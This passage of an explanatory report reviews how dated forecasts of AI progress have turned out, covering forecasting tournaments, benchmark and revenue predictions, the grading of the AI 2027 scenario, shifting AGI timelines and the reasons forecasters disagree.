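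The choice of scale matters less for this question than for most, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Scales with a maximum are an exception. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite merely because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. Generation times should be easier to measure than r, because a company can calculate them from each round's start and finish dates, without an agreed measure of A.

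## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can yet check a growth model against an actual explosion, but enough dated forecasts of AI progress have passed their dates to test how well people predict the field from inside it. Scoring works for forecasts of test results, revenue and other quantities that someone measures anyway. Most forecasts of general AI or an explosion can't be scored yet, because their dates haven't arrived or because nobody agreed in advance what would count as either one.

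### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and experts 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3 per cent and experts at 8.6 per cent.

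The same people overestimated carbon capture and green hydrogen, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned, but both would fail in a sudden acceleration.

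A group with more interest in AI did better over a shorter period. AI Digest, which runs a yearly forecasting survey, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
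|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

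The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI calculates that forecasters would still have predicted only $19.2 billion if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range that many of them used.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why forecasters overestimated scores on it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that failed these and solved all the others would have scored about 84 per cent, less than the median forecast.

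Neither the 2025 survey nor the 2022 tournament helps much in deciding whose long-run views to trust. In the survey, people who expected such capable machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk.

### Expert forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, the level predicted for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

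This set had only 15 problems, though, so 14 per cent is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added just two to those AI had already solved. The experts' forecast was still wrong, but "five years early" exaggerates how much AI had improved.

The panel's next miss was on the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires 80 per cent success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

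Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The experts seem to have given the recent trend little weight, or to have expected it to slow down.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake even though she was trying to avoid it. In January 2026 she forecast that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it (on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

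In August she scored ten other forecasts for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and event planning roughly on schedule. She had given five easier tasks an 80 per cent chance each and five harder ones 20 per cent. If those odds were right, AI should have done about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had done two of the easier tasks (beating a Pokémon game and solving the Olympiad's hardest problem) and probably a third. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests. With four and a half months left, these results are close to what accurate odds would produce, though ten tasks are too few to prove much.

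### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It also makes dated predictions for the years before then. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the pace of progress on each prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October. That took about six months from April instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace. Overall, the group put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If the rest of the scenario slowed to match, the takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

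The 65 per cent figure depends on how the group averaged its predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, while averaging by subject gives 58 to 66 per cent. The time horizon was slightly ahead of a trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but it progressed at only 0.66 of the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

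Uplift scored badly partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting value. Suppose the scenario predicted that AI's effect on research speed would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 times, and the group later decided that it had risen from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain was two thirds of the predicted one, but it looks like one third when measured from the original starting value of 1.2.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, used about 75. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been unusually slow, so the higher estimate doesn't establish that events were catching up with the scenario. The update also reports misses in the scenario's account of mid-2026,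 in which China merges its AI projects and the leading American company secures itself against criminal gangs.

The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year at the end of 2026. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July. The scenario also has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026, while Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

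The time horizon is much further from the scenario's forecast. A central trajectory for the scenario puts the 80 per cent horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. To reach that from Mythos Preview's three hours, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 14 hours, four times what the institute's experts predicted and about an eighth of the scenario's figure.

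The prediction that bears most directly on an intelligence explosion is that AI will make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment suggests that AI alone had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If two thirds of progress comes from software, as Greenblatt assumes, software research was going about twice as fast, which is on schedule. But METR's estimate of the overall speed-up from all causes ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase at either end of that range, it made overall progress between 1.24 and 2.6 times as fast, and software research between 1.4 and 3.4 times as fast.

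Accurate predictions for 2025 also can't validate the rest of the scenario, because they mostly extend existing trends, while the takeoff depends on a feedback loop that had hardly begun. Even if progress runs at 75 per cent of the predicted pace before the loop takes hold, it may not do so afterwards.

Other forecasts of rapid progress are nearing their deadlines. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability of this at about 6 per cent. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's automation index, AI was doing none of the measured research without human involvement.

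### How dates for general AI have moved

It is too early to score most forecasts of when general AI will arrive, but forecasters revise them as evidence arrives. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines will outperform people at every task and when labour will be fully automated. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks when "weakly general AI" will arrive, which it defines by a set of test results. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

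| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland: automated coder | Early 2032 (January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Before August 2028 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| AI Impacts: better than people at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |

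The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its earlier dates mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the 80 per cent horizon that he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, this change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The group's dates had moved later during 2025, so a reader who saw only one update could have concluded that the forecasts were moving in either direction.

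Metaculus forecasters moved their date later while the AI Futures Project's was getting earlier. Over a longer period, their date moved earlier, like everyone else's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review mostly drafted by AI models under human direction, reports that Metaculus estimates had fallen from 50 years away to five. The AI Impacts figures are older, since researchers gave those answers in 2023.

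The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later than Metaculus or the AI Futures Project, with medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median member of each group considers 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 50 per cent chance of AGI by about 2057. The institute will count AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agrees, so the forecast is partly about the panel's future opinions. The institute has revised a report after critics objected to how it presented another question of this kind (see the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

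### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. The medians for the two AI Impacts milestones are 69 years apart, even though the milestones sound almost equivalent. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system could replace every programmer at OpenAI without meeting this definition.

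Some of the remaining disagreement comes from forecasters giving different weights to recent trends, as the time-horizon forecasts show. But Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the same employer and use the same model and definition, yet their median forecasts in April were two years apart. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed much of the gap to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far to extrapolate from coding agents.

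Forecasts would remain uncertain even if experts agreed with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If the experts all settled on the same central forecast but stayed as unsure as before, the typical spread would shrink by only about 30 per cent.

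Much of that uncertainty comes from a few numbers that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would rise from 1 to 19 in 21 months, from August 2026 to spring 2028. A starting speed-up of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound for today's value, would move the end date to spring 2030. The difficulty of timing programmers with and without AI therefore leaves about two years of uncertainty in the forecast.

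Cotra's 2020 model went wrong in the same way. It projected three sensible quantities: spending on AI, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. A retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found the first two projections close to what happened. But she assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. Her estimate came mainly from progress on an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy gains had already been made.

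A forecaster's past success is only a partial guide to their future accuracy, because people notice the forecasts that came true and few reread the ones that turned out badly. Kokotajlo, for example, is known partly for a 2021 essay forecasting the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

The AI Futures Project expects another year of results to narrow its range of possible dates on average, but says that signs of slower progress could widen it. In early 2026, the group guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.
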